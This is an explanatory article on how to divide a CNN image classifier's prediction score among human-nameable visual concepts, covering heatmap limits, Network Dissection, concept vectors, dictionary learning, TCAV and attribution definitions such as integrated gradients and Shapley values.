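# Quantitative explanations of CNN predictions: how much each visual concept contributes to the score

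## What a concept report says about one prediction

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image model whose layers slide small learned pattern detectors over a picture. It computes a score for each class it can choose from, such as "bird" or "chain saw", and predicts the class with the highest score. The score alone does not show what in the picture produced it. A quantitative concept explanation tries to show this by dividing the score among things a person can name, such as a head, a wing or a watermark, and stating how much each one raised or lowered it.

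In the 2019 conference paper *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues break down a network's score for a photograph of a bird. The torso contributes 47.4% of the score, the head 17.8%, the joint of head and torso 15.1%, the joint of body and tail 10.1%, the wing 7.1%, and the legs and feet 2.5%. They obtain these figures by training a second model to reproduce the score as a sum of concept contributions.

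According to the first figure, nearly half of the score came from detectors that respond to the bird's torso. Detectors for the head contributed just over a sixth, and detectors for the area where the head and torso meet, roughly the neck, contributed almost as much. Together these three entries make up 80.3% of the score. The area where the body joins the tail accounts for about 10%, the wing for about 7%, and the legs and feet for about 2.5%.

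The torso's 47.4% is its share of the named parts' combined contribution to the score, and doesn't show how large that contribution is. If the parts together contributed 10, the torso's portion would be 4.74; if they contributed 2, it would be 0.95. The torso need not fill 47.4% of the picture, and hiding it would not necessarily lower the network's confidence by 47.4 points. In the experiment on object parts, Chen and colleagues trained a separate CNN for each animal category to tell that animal from random images. The percentages therefore concern why the picture counts as a bird, not why it might count as a sparrow.

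### From pixels to a probability

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses an example image of 32 by 32 pixels. A filter is a learned pattern detector, in this case a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the 75 products and a constant. The sum, called an activation, is high when the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network repeats this at each position where the filter fits, 28 across and 28 down, so the activations form a 28 by 28 grid called a feature map. Each filter produces one feature map, so six filters produce six.

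Two operations usually follow. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative activation with zero. Pooling shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, so that a small shift of the bird within the frame has little effect.

Filters in the second layer work on the feature maps of the first, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns. They also cover more of the image. After L layers of filters K pixels wide, one activation depends on a square of the image 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide. With 3 by 3 filters, that is 3 pixels after one layer and 21 after ten, or more if the network shrinks its maps along the way. A detector that covers a square three pixels wide can register an edge or a colour, but not a wing.

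Experiments broadly support this. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated each filter and traced the activations back to the pixels that caused them. They found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, measured the same progression. They compared where each filter responded with images in which people had labelled colours, textures, parts and objects, and counted the filters that matched a labelled concept. The table gives their counts for AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers.

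| Type of detector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| All filters in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

The first two layers contain no part detectors. Texture detectors are most numerous in the fourth layer and outnumber part detectors even in the last, so the top layer of an ordinary CNN is not a neat set of bird-part detectors. Zhang and Zhu (2018) point out in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* that a single late filter may also respond to several parts, such as both the head and the tail. For the bird report, Chen and colleagues used CNNs with a special training method that pushes each filter in the top layer towards one part, and people then named each filter.

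The last layers of the network combine the final feature maps into one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Each probability therefore depends on every score. If "bird" scores 5 and "cat", the only other class, scores 2, the probability of "bird" is about 95%. If the score for "cat" rises to 5, the probability of "bird" falls to 50%, even though its own score has not changed. Chen and colleagues avoid this by explaining the score before softmax, and "prediction score" below refers to that score.

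CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers have since taken over, as Li and colleagues note, but most methods for dividing up a score came from work on CNNs.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The most common way to explain an image model's prediction is a heatmap, a layer of colour over the image that marks the regions that mattered. Grad-CAM, a widely used technique from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, is a good example, because its recipe makes plain which information survives. It starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, A¹ to Aⁿ. For each map, it computes how fast the class score would change if the activation at each position changed slightly, and averages these rates into one weight, α. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position, and sets negative totals to zero:

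heatmap = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + … + αₙAⁿ)

For the networks in the paper the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the image.

The addition hides how much each concept contributed. If one filter responds to red patches and another to round eyes, and both are active on the bird's head, the heatmap shows only their combined value there. Setting negative totals to zero then removes regions that counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because they wanted to locate the object, and the maps located it less well with the negative values left in. They acknowledge that in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap easily finds the cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They therefore combine the heatmap with a sharper pixel-level method, which brings out stripes and pointed ears, but the viewer still has to decide which of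 these contributed to the score.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest example of how far a viewer can go wrong with a heatmap. Its heatmap for a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, is strongest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer cannot tell from it whether colour or shape was decisive, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. The location is not very informative either, because heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whichever bird is in the picture. When the researchers separated the evidence filter by filter, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture that lay mostly on the torso, away from the brightest part of the heatmap.

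In the same paper, a network estimated age from three portraits. All three heatmaps highlight the eyes, but the researchers found that different features explained the highlighting: large irises for the youngest face, visible eye whites and eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest.

Mistaken predictions make the gap more obvious. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, show a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a CNN classified as "shovel". The heatmap doesn't explain the error. Their concept method suggests that the network had detected "dirt" and "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they shovel snow. A viewer who saw a highlighted leg would think of a spacesuit. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) makes this mismatch its main criticism of heatmaps. It describes a model that classified six images as a balloon, a racket, two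 volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball, but classified a collage of crops from those images as "basketball". A person would probably have given a different name to whatever the model detected in the crops.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that many methods highlight pixels but connect them poorly to meaningful concepts.

### One picture and a whole class

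The bird report concerns one photograph. Much research on CNNs is about a broader question, such as what a network generally uses to recognise birds, and the two are easy to confuse. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call an explanation local if it covers a single image, semi-local if it covers a class or concept, and global if it covers the whole model.

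Chen and colleagues illustrate why the difference matters with a standing bird and a flying one. A network may rely mainly on the head for the first and give more weight to the wing for the second. This example is not a measurement, but it shows how an average can mislead. If the wing contributed 5% of the score for every standing bird and 45% for every flying bird, the average across equal numbers of each would be 25%, which is not the wing's contribution in any of the pictures.

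Class summaries are useful for showing which concepts come from an object's surroundings. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues found concepts that seem to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four belong to the people and places around chain saws. But this summary would be a poor explanation for a photograph of a chain saw on a shop shelf, which contains no jeans or trees.

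Summaries of a whole model need the same caution. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against the view, common for several years, that CNNs recognise objects mostly by texture. The researchers damaged one kind of cue at a time. ResNet50, a standard CNN, kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut the images into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Shuffling was the more severe treatment, since by their own measures it left less than a fifth of the shape, while smoothing left about half of the texture. The result is still hard to reconcile with a network that depends mainly on texture. However, it doesn't show which cue matters most in any single image, and for the Northern Flicker the texture of its dotted plumage contributed most.

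### Two demands and three questions

Chen and colleagues require an explanation to be both semantic and quantitative. A semantic explanation uses clear visual concepts instead of raw pixels or internal features with no evident meaning. A quantitative one divides the prediction score among those concepts. A heatmap gives numbers without tying them to concepts. Zhou and colleagues' catalogue of filters does include concepts, but counting detectors doesn't measure how much any of them mattered for a given picture.

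In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote that, to their knowledge, no previous study had met both demands at once. This seems slightly overstated, because Zhang and Zhu had already described a decision tree meant to show which object parts a CNN used for a prediction and how much each contributed. The explanations have a practical purpose, since Chen and colleagues expect those that conflict with common sense to expose faulty representations inside the network.

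Before drawing such a conclusion, a reader needs to check three things about a concept report, the first being which concepts it uses. The bird report has entries only for body parts, not for colour, plumage or background, so if a "torso" filter in fact responds to feathers, the report will attribute the filter's contribution to the torso.

How much a concept contributes also depends on how "contribute" is defined, because a concept can be strongly present in an image and matter little to the prediction. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph of a car with a grey square and found that the most active feature map in the top layer responded to text on the car, whereas the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Ranking concepts by activation would put the text first, while ranking them by the effect of hiding them would put the wheel first. The bird report uses a third definition,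 and Chen and colleagues also required every weight to be positive, so no part of the bird could have counted against "bird", whatever the network computed.

Finally, the bird report doesn't show how much of the score the concepts leave unexplained. Its six percentages add up to exactly 100, with no remainder, so a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the six parts account for nearly all of this bird's score or only half of it. Chen and colleagues accept that hand-picked concepts usually cannot capture everything a network does, and they measure the shortfall, but they report it separately and over whole sets of images.

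## What counts as a visual concept

A visual concept is a part, object, attribute, material or texture that a person can recognise and that corresponds to something measurable in the network, such as a filter's activation. The torso, the largest entry in the bird report, links a word that people understand to a group of filters inside the network. Outlining the torso in the photograph is not enough by itself, because nothing connects the outline to the score.

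Researchers connect visual concepts to a network in four main ways. They name the network's existing filters, train a detector on labelled examples, search the activations for recurring patterns without labels, or cut the image into segments and see how the network responds to them. The choice determines which concepts an explanation can include and how far a reader can trust their names.

### Naming the network's own filters

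The AlexNet counts in the previous section come from a procedure that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. They first assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them precise to the pixel. They then treated every filter as a candidate detector for every label:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
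2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the labelled area across the whole collection.

The comparison gives an overlap score:

overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. A filter counts as a detector if its highest score exceeds 0.04, and it is named after the label that produced that score.

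This threshold is low. Suppose a filter marks 1,000 pixels and the labelled wings also cover 1,000. The filter passes if 77 pixels belong to both areas, since 77 ÷ 1,923 is just over 0.04. More than nine-tenths of the pixels it marks would then lie outside any wing. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. That supports using the counts to compare networks, but it doesn't make any one filter's name more exact.

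Crowdworkers also judged the names. They saw the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each filter in an AlexNet trained on scenes, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among the filters that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first. For names that people had written, the figures were 91% and 82%. Part of the gap arises because Broden has few labels for low-level patterns, and a filter scores badly if its concept is missing from the collection. For example, one filter that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was automatically named "crosswalk".

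There is no obvious reason for single filters to have meanings. The activations of 256 filters at one position form a point in a space with 256 axes, and any other set of perpendicular axes would carry the same information. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes at random, the new ones matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, so training had aligned the original filters unusually closely with nameable concepts. The network didn't need this alignment to be accurate, because a network adjusted for the rotation would classify every image exactly as before.

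Chen and colleagues trained their bird network to align its filters with parts of the bird by adding a penalty, called a filter loss, to the usual training objective. The loss compares each feature map with a set of templates, each with a single peak at a different position, and with one empty template. The penalty is low if a filter responds at one compact spot in pictures of birds and does not respond in other pictures. Nobody labels the parts during training, so the training process determines which part each filter detects.

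The loss rewards a compact response, which doesn't guarantee a single meaning. A filter for the place where the head meets the torso satisfies the loss as well as a filter for the head, and the bird report has an entry for that joint. The method also requires a specially trained network, so it can't explain an ordinary network already in use.

### Training a detector on labelled examples

A concept need not match a filter. Fel, Boutin and colleagues credit Been Kim and colleagues with the first method that represents concepts as directions (*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, 2023). To find a direction for "striped", a researcher passes pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network up to a chosen layer, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the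 direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and an image whose activations lie further along it contains more of the concept.

This gives the researcher full control over the names, but someone has to gather the examples, and the method can find only concepts someone thought to look for. Broden provides ready-made examples, and a method described in a later section trains vectors on it to split a score.

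There is a subtler problem with the direction itself. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction in which a network writes a concept into its activations from the direction that best reads it out. They describe the activations x at one position as

x = αs + βd

where s is the concept's own direction, α is the amount of the concept, and βd is unrelated variation. Take a layer with only two filters, and let s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1). To measure α, a detector has to ignore d, so it must be perpendicular to it. The vector w = (1, −1) does this, because multiplying it with x gives exactly α. Yet w is a poor guide to how the network stores the concept. A larger amount of the concept raises the first activation and leaves the second alone, whereas a step along w lowers the second.

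A trained classifier supplies something like w, which can locate the concept in an image. To learn how the score changes as the concept grows stronger, a researcher should move the activations along s instead.

### Finding directions without labels

The third approach lets the activations suggest the concepts. Researchers take many images, usually of one class, and arrange their activations in a matrix A with a row for each image and a column for each filter. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

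A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one image contains. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed that several well-known methods solve this problem, called dictionary learning. All of them minimise the squared difference between A and UVᵀ and differ only in their constraints.

| Technique | Constraint | How it describes one image |
|---|---|---|
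| k-means clustering | Each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | As exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | VᵀV = I, so the concept vectors are perpendicular | As a mix of positive and negative amounts |
| Non-negative factorisation | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | As a sum of concepts, with nothing subtracted |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero entries per row | As a few concepts from a large stock |

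Suppose a layer has two filters, an image activates them at (3, 2), and the concept vectors are (1, 0) for "ear" and (1, 1) for "fur". Non-negative factorisation describes the image as one unit of ear plus two of fur, which adds up to exactly (3, 2). With the same two vectors, k-means would represent the image by only the nearer one, fur, so the description would omit the ear.

ACE (Automatic Concept Extraction) cuts the images of a class into segments of several sizes, passes the segments through the network, groups their activations with k-means, and takes the centre of each cluster as a concept vector. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) typically applies non-negative factorisation to the feature maps before they are averaged over positions, so its concepts have a location in the image. CRAFT, the method behind the "shovel" example, applies the factorisation to the activations of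 image crops after the network has averaged them over positions, and can repeat the procedure to break a broad concept into narrower ones.

PCA gives the closest reconstruction for a given number of concepts, but it does this by finding the directions in which the images vary. If every picture of a dog shows the head, the head hardly varies, and PCA may miss it.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared three of the techniques on ten classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These are their results for the last layer of ResNet50:

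| Measure | PCA | Non-negative factorisation | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of concept amounts that are zero | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured stability by extracting concepts repeatedly from different subsets of the images, pairing each concept with its closest counterpart, and calculating how far the pairs differed. PCA's 0.38 means that its concepts depend heavily on which images are used, so two researchers with different samples of bird photographs could produce reports that list different concepts. Non-negative factorisation had a reconstruction error only 0.03 higher than PCA's and was far more stable, so they recommended it as the best compromise. All three methods had large errors, though, so their concepts left much of the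 activations undescribed.

### Newer comparisons

That recommendation came before sparse autoencoders became the usual tool. The 2023 paper included them in its formula but not in its table. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested them on five image models, including ResNet50, although its fullest results are for DINOv2, a transformer. A common type of sparse autoencoder reproduced 89.5% of the variation in the activations, against 55.5% for a variant of non-negative factorisation.

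The autoencoder was less stable, however, scoring 0.54 against 0.93 (higher is better in this paper, the reverse of the 2023 table). Fel, Lubana and colleagues take this to mean that a second training run on the same data keeps roughly half the concepts and replaces the rest. They raised its stability to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, by requiring each concept vector to stay close to a weighted average of real activations.

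Their test on ResNet50 checks more directly whether the techniques find the right concepts. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, and tested whether any single concept could show that a given object was present. Accuracy was 76% for k-means, 83% for PCA, 82% for the common autoencoder and 96% for their own version. The lower scores are less impressive than they look because the four objects came from sets of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

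Other comparisons favour different methods. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) measured how well single concepts matched labelled objects in photographs of scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the autoencoder scored 0.224, PCA 0.093, a form of non-negative factorisation 0.088 and k-means 0.031. The autoencoder had 16,384 concepts and PCA at most 1,024, which probably helped, but k-means also had 16,384 and came last. The model analysed was again a transformer, DINOv3. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) reports about 99% accuracy for an image classifier whether it used k-means, PCA or non-negative factorisation. The final method uses k-means, which had the best scores for sparsity and faithfulness.

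Instability is still a problem in 2026. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from known concepts so that they could check the concepts recovered from them. One standard autoencoder recovered the concepts' directions almost perfectly when there were about 3,000 concepts, with a similarity of 0.98, but the similarity was only 0.18 when there were about 12,000. They traced part of the problem to the autoencoder estimating all the amounts in U in a single pass, and replaced that pass with a separate optimisation for each input. On real vision and language transformers, this raised the agreement between concept vectors from different runs by 17.6% over the average of six autoencoders.

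Choi and colleagues also found that the concepts change depending on how many a researcher asks for. With their method, one "golden retriever" concept in a small dictionary corresponded to six concepts, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes, in a dictionary four times as large. Reports on the same network could therefore list the retriever once or spread it over six lines.

### Starting from segments

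Segments are an attractive starting point because people can easily recognise a region of a picture. ACE used them, and a more recent method described in *CBM-Bench* (2026) gets its segments from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, and groups them into concepts with k-means. Other methods use the segments of a single picture directly and calculate each one's share of the score with Shapley values, which the next section explains.

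Concepts built from segments may not reflect the network being explained. The SAM2 method groups segments using features from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. Two segments with similar CLIP features may have quite different effects in another network, so a group counts as a concept of the target network only after someone has measured that network's response to it. Cutting out a segment can also disturb the response, since an isolated wing on a blank background is unlike the photographs on which most networks train. Fel, Boutin and colleagues warn that ACE's segments may bias its explanations for this kind of reason.

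### Filters and directions that resist a name

The definition becomes a problem when one filter represents several concepts. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that filter 1660 in a late layer of ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Anyone who labeled this filter "clock display" would wrongly attribute part of the score for a cauliflower picture to a clock.

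A filter that matters to two classes may still detect a single concept, such as fur shared by several breeds of dog. To check this, Hesse and colleagues looked at which filters in the preceding layer drive it for each class. If the same filters drive it in similar proportions for both classes, it probably detects one shared concept. For filter 1660, the similarity was 0.47, where 1 means identical proportions. They counted anything below 0.5 as a mix of concepts.

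They then split the filter into two copies and removed the inputs that mainly serve cauliflowers from one and the inputs that mainly serve clocks from the other. Inputs that serve both would now count twice, so they subtracted a third copy containing only those inputs, which restores the original activation. The network's predictions stay the same, and a report can list the two meanings separately. Across all the mixed filters in that layer, each copy responded slightly more strongly to its own concept than the original filter had, and hardly at all to the other. But the test compares classes, so it would miss a filter that mixes the head and tail of the same bird.

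Conversely, a concept can be spread over many filters. Examining the filters one at a time will not reveal it, because each carries only a fraction. *Network Dissection* can't assign such a concept its own filter, but a concept vector can represent it by combining any number of filters. For example, earlier researchers had catalogued the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a well-studied CNN, and found gaps in the series. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that were invisible in single filters, and also to separate some mixed filters into clearer parts. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, has since applied the technique to later layers of the same network.

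Some directions have no name. In the test on scenes, the PCA component that best matched "toilet" had no obvious meaning, and the k-means cluster that best matched "person" responded to roads. Other directions need a phrase. For example, Fel, Lubana and colleagues found a concept in DINOv2 that responds to barbers but not to their clients. A direction that nobody can describe isn't a visual concept under the definition used here, however much it affects the score. A careful report would count it in the residual, the part of the score that the named concepts don't account for, because giving it the nearest available word would make the report look more complete than it is.

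The most deceptive case is probably a name that fits only the images that activate the concept most. Researchers now often name a concept by collecting those images and asking a language model to describe what they have in common, as in *ConceptScope* (2025). *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) objects that this evidence is only correlational. If the top images all show a dog on a lawn, either one could be causing the activation. The paper instead proposes feeding the vision model a blank white image, artificially raising the concept's activation, and having a language model connected to it describe what appears to be there.

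*Network Dissection* has a similar limit. It names a filter from the highest 0.5% of its activations, but the filter's contribution to the score also includes weaker ones. A filter that responds strongly to wings and weakly to leaves will be named "wing", so in a photograph of a bird in a tree, some of the contribution reported for wings will come from the leaves.

### Detected but not used

Even a well-named, stable concept may have no influence on a prediction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on grass. The concept "grass" may be important for describing the network's activations, yet the network may be able to recognise the dog without it. Measurements showed something similar for the car in the previous section, where the text on the car strongly activated a filter but mattered less to the classifier than the wheel.

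A concept can be detectable in a CNN's activations without affecting the score for a particular class. In the last layer of many CNNs, that score is a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose that grass raises two activations equally, so that its concept vector is (1, 1), and that the weights for "St Bernard" are 2 and −2. The two effects cancel, so the amount of grass in the picture doesn't change the score, though a detector would still find the grass easily. If the weights for "lawn mower" are 1 and 1, each unit of grass raises that score by 2. Whether a network uses a concept therefore depends on the class.

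None of the four approaches can establish by itself whether a concept affects the score. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that detectors show where a concept is but not whether later layers respond to it. The same limitation applies to the methods that search without labels, because these are designed to reproduce the activations, and an activation can be large without affecting the score. Conversely, a small error in reproducing an activation matters a great deal if the network multiplies it by a large weight.

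*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured how ResNet-34's predictions change when its activations are replaced with versions rebuilt from the discovered concepts. All the test images were ones the network had originally classified correctly. With concepts from CRAFT, only 40% of the predictions for the class "train" were still correct. On average across ten ImageNet classes, ICE reproduced the activations more accurately than CRAFT, but the resulting predictions differed more from the original ones.

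Bhusal and colleagues' own method, *FACE*, adds to non-negative factorisation a penalty for changing the network's predictions, and it kept every prediction correct in the classes they show. In a network that recognised grey hair in portraits, the leading concept was hair according to CRAFT, the forehead according to ICE and facial features according to *FACE*. Hair is the explanation a person would most expect, but Bhusal and colleagues argue that the network did not rely on it. They did not test whether people can understand the concepts from *FACE* as easily as those from the other methods.

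## What it means for a concept to contribute

A network can detect a concept without using it, as the example of the St Bernard on grass illustrated. A concept that it does use may still account for very little of a particular score. Three quantities distinguish these cases. The presence of a concept is how strongly the network detects it in an image, whether or not the prediction depends on it. The score's sensitivity to the concept is how fast the score changes when the presence changes slightly. The concept's contribution is the signed amount of the score that an explanation assigns to it for that image.

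Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate sensitivity from contribution with a formula for an investor's capital after ten years:

capital = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar adds $10 to the capital if it goes into the second investment but only $1.05 if it goes into the first, so the capital is far more sensitive to the second. But if the investor put $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, the first contributed $1,050 and the second $100.

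A concept's presence is also easy to mistake for its contribution. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) treat a concept as a property of the image, unrelated to any model's prediction. One of their measures is a concept's average presence in the images a model assigns to a class. They take a high value as a sign that the class requires the concept. If most St Bernards in a collection of images stood on grass, grass would have a high value for that class even if it did not affect the network's predictions.

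### TCAV counts images

The best-known concept score measures sensitivity, and only its sign. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a researcher takes these steps:

1. Train a concept vector for "striped" on labelled examples, as the previous section described.
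2. For each zebra image, calculate how fast the "zebra" score changes as the activations move slightly along that vector.
3. Count the images in which the score rises, and divide by the number of zebra images.

If the score rises in 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. As Kim and colleagues note, this result depends only on the sign of each rate. It therefore does not mean that stripes supplied 90% of any zebra's score. A concept that raises the score at a rate of 0.01 in all 100 images gets a TCAV score of 1. A concept with a rate of 5 in 90 images and −0.1 in the other 10 gets 0.9, although it has far more influence on most of the images.

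A neutral TCAV score is 50%, not 0. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calculated the TCAV score of "dog" for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in ResNet50. The scores were clearly high for dog breeds and mostly close to 50% for the other classes, as expected for an irrelevant concept. Reading these scores as shares would wrongly imply that "dog" contributes half the class score for most objects that aren't dogs.

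When the last layer computes a weighted sum, the sensitivity is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In the previous section's example, each unit of grass raised the "lawn mower" score by 2 in every picture, which gives a TCAV score of 1. For "St Bernard", the effects cancelled, which gives 0, the same TCAV score as for a concept that lowered the class score in every picture.

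Counting signs also makes the result unstable for weak concepts. The concept vector depends on which example images the researcher uses, and if the true sensitivity is near zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip the sensitivity's sign. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show that using more examples makes the vector more stable but doesn't necessarily stabilize the result. They replace the count of signs with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half instead of zero or one. The usual remedy is to train several vectors on separate batches of examples and average their scores, but Schnoor and colleagues find that it is generally better to train one vector on all the examples. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that a concept's score also includes the effects of other concepts that tend to occur with it, which better statistics won't fix.

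TCAV is still useful for the class-level question it was built for. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks without captions to see how much each had relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely tracked the results. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from the same kind of network identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

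Researchers still present sensitivity as contribution. In *Beyond Heatmaps* (July 2026), Hossain, Amirli and colleagues describe a classifier that reasons over a graph of concepts. To rank the concepts, they calculate how fast the predicted class's probability changes with each of a concept's features, then add up the absolute values of these rates. They describe the total as how much the concept contributes. But taking absolute values discards the sign, and a rate of change doesn't account for how much of the concept the image contains.

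Using the probability p causes another distortion because, with two classes, the rate includes the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.008 when p is 99.15%, the confidence of the melanoma diagnosis in Hossain and colleagues' example. The same concept would therefore appear about 30 times less important in the confident case. The numbers are not amounts of the score, but the factor doesn't affect the order of concepts within an image because they all share it. Deletion tests in the paper support that order.

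### Four ways to calculate a contribution

Let S(a, b) be a score that depends on the presence of two concepts, a and b, and let a presence of 0 mean that a concept is absent. There are four common definitions of the contribution of a:

- **Gradient times presence** multiplies the sensitivity at the actual image by the presence: a × ∂S/∂a.
- **Removal** subtracts the score without the concept from the score with it: S(a, b) − S(0, b).
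- **Integrated gradients** raises all the concepts together, in a straight line from absent to their actual presence. It averages the sensitivity to a along the way and multiplies the average by a.
- **The Shapley value**, from game theory, adds the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in the score when a joins.

Ancona and colleagues write the first three definitions in a common notation for a network's inputs, and the same formulas work for concepts. The table applies all four definitions to three simple scores, with both concepts at a presence of 1. Each cell lists the contribution of a, then of b.

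| Score | Value | Gradient times presence | Removal | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All four give the same result for 2a + b, because each unit of a adds 2 whatever the value of b. Explanations are therefore simplest where the network computes a weighted sum.

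The score max(0, a + b − 1) behaves like "a and b" because it is 0 when only one concept is present and 1 when both are. Removing either concept lowers the score from 1 to 0, so removal assigns 1 to each, and the contributions add up to twice the score. Integrated gradients raises both concepts from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for each concept is 0 until both reach 0.5 and 1 after that, so each contributes the average, 0.5. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the concepts can be added. The first concept adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each contributes 0.5.

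The score min(1, a + b) behaves like "a or b". When both concepts are fully present (a = b = 1), removing either one leaves the score at 1, so measuring contribution by removal assigns 0 to both. The gradient is also 0, because a small change in either concept's presence doesn't affect the score. Yet without both concepts, the score would be 0. If a network can recognise a bird equally well from its head or its wing, a report based on removal could list both contributions as zero.

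Gradient times presence gives the same answers as removal in the table, but the two can differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses an example in which the score depends on a single input. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times presence assigns the input a contribution of 0, while the other three definitions assign it the full score of 1.

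Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have the advantage of completeness, meaning that their contributions always add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with every concept absent. That makes them natural candidates for dividing up a score, but a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct division. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the score min(a, b), where a = 1 and b = 3. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), a is always the smaller of the two and alone determines the score, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley value gives each concept 0.5, since the score stays at 0 until both are present. The researchers admit that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

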